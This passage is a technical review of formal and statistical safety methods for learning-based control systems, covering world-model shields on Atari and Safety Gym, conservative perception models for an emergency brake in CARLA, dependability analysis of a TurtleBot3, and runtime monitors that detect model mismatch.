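*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses DreamerV3's world model as a shield, adding a network that predicts safety violations. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps, and further networks estimate the violations from there to step 30. The action goes ahead if at least 99 percent of the futures are safe. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over. The 99 percent threshold follows the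 same margin rule as before. The designer accepts a risk of 10 percent and reserves 9 of those percentage points for errors in the estimate.

They tested the shield on five Atari games with rules such as not crashing the car or not running out of oxygen. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with one random seed. A second comparison agent, also based on DreamerV3, had an adaptive penalty for violations instead of a shield:

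| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

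The shield reduced violations in every game, by 97 percent in Kung-Fu Master but by only 21 percent in Enduro, where two older algorithms without a world model had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Shielding did not lower the scores. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest, probably correctly, that this is because the safety rules mostly forbid things that lose the game anyway. Because the experiments used a single seed, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

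Safe behaviour lowers returns more in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal past hazards. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, found that returns were very uneven with the original shield. They attribute this to the task policy repeatedly steering through the hazard while the shield brakes, so that the robot makes little progress. To address this, they also penalised the task policy for predicted violations. In the simplest task, the version with the plainest penalty committed 9,354 violations in a million frames, compared with 24,996 for the agent that had only an adaptive penalty. The returns were 17.3 and 19.2 respectively. In a harder task, violations fell from 52,157 to 29,720 and the return from 15.8 to 10.6. These are averages over five seeds.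 In a run ten times as long, the plainest-penalty version became unstable, while two versions with more elaborate penalties did not.

In RECREG's version for images, by Goodall and Belardinelli, the shield simulates the backup policy taking over after the proposed action, as in the version for small MDPs. This is closer to what would happen if the shield intervened at the next step. The 2023 shield instead simulates the task policy continuing, so it may block a harmless action because of a mistake the task policy would make ten steps later.

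RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on the past. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one rule requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG's version for small MDPs tracks this rule exactly with a 31-state automaton, while its version for images uses a neural network that learns to recognise violations from the latent state. Over five seeds, the agent earned higher returns than the comparison agents and had a low violation rate under both sets of rules tested. Good play mostly satisfies the other set of rules anyway, so an agent without a safety mechanism rarely broke it either.

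### How accurate the world model would have to be

The guarantee behind these shields requires the learned model to be close to the true system. In the 2023 version, the total variation distance between the two must be at most ε/n in every state, where ε is the error margin and n is the number of steps. With the Atari settings, this limit is 0.09/30 = 0.003. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and suggest it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety.

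Even 0.003 is slightly too large because, as in RECREG's proof, it leaves too little of the margin for the error from simulating a limited number of futures. The 2024 version avoids this problem by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence to ε²/(2n²). By Pinsker's inequality, this keeps the total variation distance below ε/(2n), which is 0.0015 for the same settings.

The limited number of simulated futures is a minor concern. If the world model assigned a 5.5 percent risk to a violation, the chance of seeing at most five violations in 512 futures would be about one in ten million, so the shield would almost never approve the action because of sampling error. But if the world model itself assigns too little probability to the danger, the shield will approve a dangerous action every time.

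The accuracy requirement is hard to meet by counting outcomes. For a single action with four possible outcomes, a standard inequality requires about 310,000 samples to bring the total variation distance below 0.003 with 95 percent confidence. The Atari agents took 10 million steps in total, enough for 32 such actions. A neural network needs fewer samples because it generalises across similar situations, but the inequality does not measure how well it does so.

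DreamerV3's training objective reduces a related divergence, and Goodall and Belardinelli use it in the hope that their theorems will apply. But training lowers an average over the states the agent has visited, while the theorem requires a limit for every state. DreamerV3 also uses "free bits", which stops penalising the divergence once it is below a set level. For the 2024 theorem with the Atari settings, the divergence would have to be below 0.0000045. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. The theorem also assumes that the shield identifies the unsafe states it simulates, which depends on the separate network that predicts violations.

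The violation counts do not test the guarantee, because they cover the whole of training, including the period when the world model has learned very little, while the guarantee covers only the next 30 steps from a given state. A direct test would start from states in which the shield predicts a low risk, let the task policy continue for 30 steps without intervention and count how often a violation follows. A few hundred such trials would be enough to check a limit of 10 percent, and they would take very little computation in a simulator. Goodall and Belardinelli say that the guarantee for the image version of RECREG holds when the model is correctly calibrated. Without a direct test, the main evidence for these shields is that agents with them broke the rules less often.

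### Camera errors as transition probabilities

The shields above use one network to predict both how the world moves and what the camera will show. An engineer who already has equations for the car's motion can keep them and estimate only the camera system's errors. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for an emergency brake. A car approaches a stationary obstacle while YOLO11, a neural network for detecting objects in images, runs at each step. If YOLO11 does not detect the obstacle, the car does not brake in that step, so the probability of a missed detection becomes a transition probability in the model of the car.

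The detection probability depends on the distance to the obstacle, which is continuous, so Cleaveland and colleagues divide the distance into bins. They compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, dividing the allowed error among the bins. Each interval covers only the average probability over its bin. In their test with an artificial detector, the detection probability is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. For a bin between these distances, a large sample would give a narrow interval around 0.50, which excludes the correct value at both ends.

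They therefore fit a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. In the example this adds 0.245 on each side, so the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. It is wider than the true range of 0.38 to 0.62 because the data might come mostly from one end of the bin. Narrow bins need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider. PRISM then combines the intervals with a worst-case model of the car's motion and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of stopping in time.

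Cleaveland and colleagues compared these bounds with crashes in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. They collected 181,000 images in 500 approaches at 6 m/s. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and used the emergency brake. It crashed 330 times, which gives a 95 percent interval of 62 to 70 percent for the true crash probability. The computed bounds contained this whole interval at every bin width they tried. Without the widening step, the bounds were right only for narrow bins. An earlier method that uses the observed frequencies without confidence intervals was wrong at every width.

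This is stronger evidence than the left-turn experiment provides, because CARLA produced the crashes independently of the interval MDP. The bounds also held even though the images came from slow approaches at constant speed and the crashes happened at 20 m/s under braking. However, a system that crashes two times out of three is an easy case for a statistical comparison. This experiment does not show how tight or reliable the bounds would be for a brake that fails once in 10,000 approaches.

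The proof also assumes that the true detection probability varies within a bin by no more than the logistic curve does. If the detector fails to detect the obstacle over a one-metre stretch, for instance because of how the software resizes the image, a smooth curve fitted to 200 metres of data will miss the gap. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theoretical analysis to future work. In CARLA, bounds computed directly from the logistic regression failed for narrow bins, so the real detector does not follow such a curve exactly.

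Another weakness is that the model treats detections in successive images as independent once the distance is known. Suppose the detector misses the obstacle in 10 percent of images and the car crashes after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.001. If low sun causes the misses and lasts for the whole approach, the probability is 0.1. The data have the same problem, since a 5-metre bin contains about 4,300 images from 500 approaches, or nearly nine consecutive images from each. If the images from one approach are almost identical, the effective sample size is closer to 500, and the intervals should be about three times as wide. Including lighting as a state variable would address both problems, but the engineer would need enough data for each kind of light.

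Earlier studies of perception had larger gaps. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, the 2023 case study *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu and colleagues, uses confidence intervals for the vision component but does not account for changes within a discrete state.

### A robot described by its distance to obstacles

In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang use both a simulator and a physical TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. The robot has to reach a goal in a laboratory with static and moving objects. They train its policy in simulation and then build a Markov chain from recorded runs. Each state in the chain represents a level of risk rather than the robot's exact position. More than 3 metres from the nearest obstacle counts as negligible risk,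 2 to 3 metres as the next level, and so on up to a crash.

The transition probabilities are the observed frequencies of moving from one risk level to another. PRISM uses them to compute the probability of finishing without a crash and measures of how well the robot recovers from danger. One such measure is robustness, which the paper defines as the probability of completing the mission after reaching the highest risk level short of a crash. Dong and colleagues found that ordinary training did not improve these properties, so they recommend including the properties in the training objective.

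The results hardly changed once the sample exceeded 300 runs, and Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the sample is large enough. They mention that confidence intervals are available for such chains but do not compute them. A stable result can still be wrong, because if none of the 300 runs includes a crash, PRISM returns a crash probability of 0, although the runs support only an upper bound of 1 percent.

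The choice of states introduces an error that more runs would not reduce. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall may be driving towards it or away from it, but both cases belong to the same state, so the chain assigns them the same risk, averaged over the recorded runs. If the robot later works in narrower corridors, it will approach walls more often and the average will no longer be correct. The method requires only recorded runs, so an engineer could also use it for agents whose surroundings nobody can describe in equations, such as software agents built on language models. For those agents, it would be even harder to find a few states that capture everything relevant to the risk.

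The way the chain ends a mission also affects the result. Dong and colleagues assume that the mission ends with the same probability at each step, chosen to match the average mission length. Suppose every mission takes 100 steps and the robot crashes with probability 0.01 per step. The true crash probability is 63 percent. In the chain, many missions end early and a few last very long, so the crash probability is only 50 percent. The difference almost disappears when crashes are rare. At 0.0001 per step, both figures are about 1 percent.

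None of the studies described so far compares a computed bound with the failure rate of a physical machine, although that would be more informative than any of these tests. Dong and colleagues use a physical robot but compute estimates rather than bounds. Cleaveland and colleagues have bounds and independently produced crashes, but only in a simulator. Katz and colleagues compare their bound for the collision avoidance networks loosely based on ACAS X with simulations of the same aircraft model.

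One likely reason is the time required. If a robot mission takes five minutes, 300 missions without a failure take 25 hours and support a bound of 1 percent on the failure probability. A bound of 0.01 percent would take 30,000 missions, or 104 days without a break. A comparison could start with a larger bound, however. An engineer could choose a difficult course on which the computed bound is 20 percent and count failures in 100 runs, which would take about one working day. If 40 of them failed, the model would clearly be wrong.

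### Noticing that the model no longer fits

A monitor that compares the model with what happens during operation could detect some of these errors before they cause a failure. How quickly it detects them depends on the kind of error. In the left-turn model, a pedestrian never moves faster than 2 m/s, so if a pedestrian runs at 4 m/s, a monitor with accurate sensors can detect the error in one step.

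Wrong probabilities take much longer to detect. The model assumes that the pedestrian walks at 2 m/s in one third of all steps. If the true share is one half, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate needs about 70 observations to detect the difference nine times out of ten, but a left turn takes only about 28 steps. The monitor could combine observations from many pedestrians, but it would detect the error only after the car had made several turns with the wrong model. The monitor would also need a confidence sequence or a similar method, since it repeats the test after every step.

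Rare events are as difficult for a monitor as for the engineer who estimated the model. If one driver in 1,000 fails to yield and the model gives this zero probability, the monitor will first observe such a driver after 1,000 encounters on average, and that encounter may end in a collision. Monitors for perception can react earlier because they check the input rather than the outcome. Cleaveland and colleagues mention detectors that flag unfamiliar images, on which a neural network is more likely to be wrong, but note that these detectors do not guarantee correct predictions on the remaining images.

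The system also needs a way to respond when the monitor raises an alarm. Bouton and colleagues describe a design from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) in which the agent may take exploratory actions when its surroundings differ from the model. Once the model is known to be wrong, the actions it lists as safe are no longer guaranteed to be safe, so there is less reason to restrict the agent to them. The agent can use this freedom to learn in a simulator, but on a public road most engineers would prefer the car to slow down and stop.

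Stopping can also be unsafe. The fallback in the left-turn study is hard braking, and the claim that this is always safe depends on how other road users behave. If the alarm went off because another driver behaved in a way the model excludes, that driver may not react to a car that stops in the middle of the intersection. The justification for a fallback therefore must not rely on the assumption that has just failed. For a delivery robot on a pavement, a low top speed and a soft bumper may be enough.
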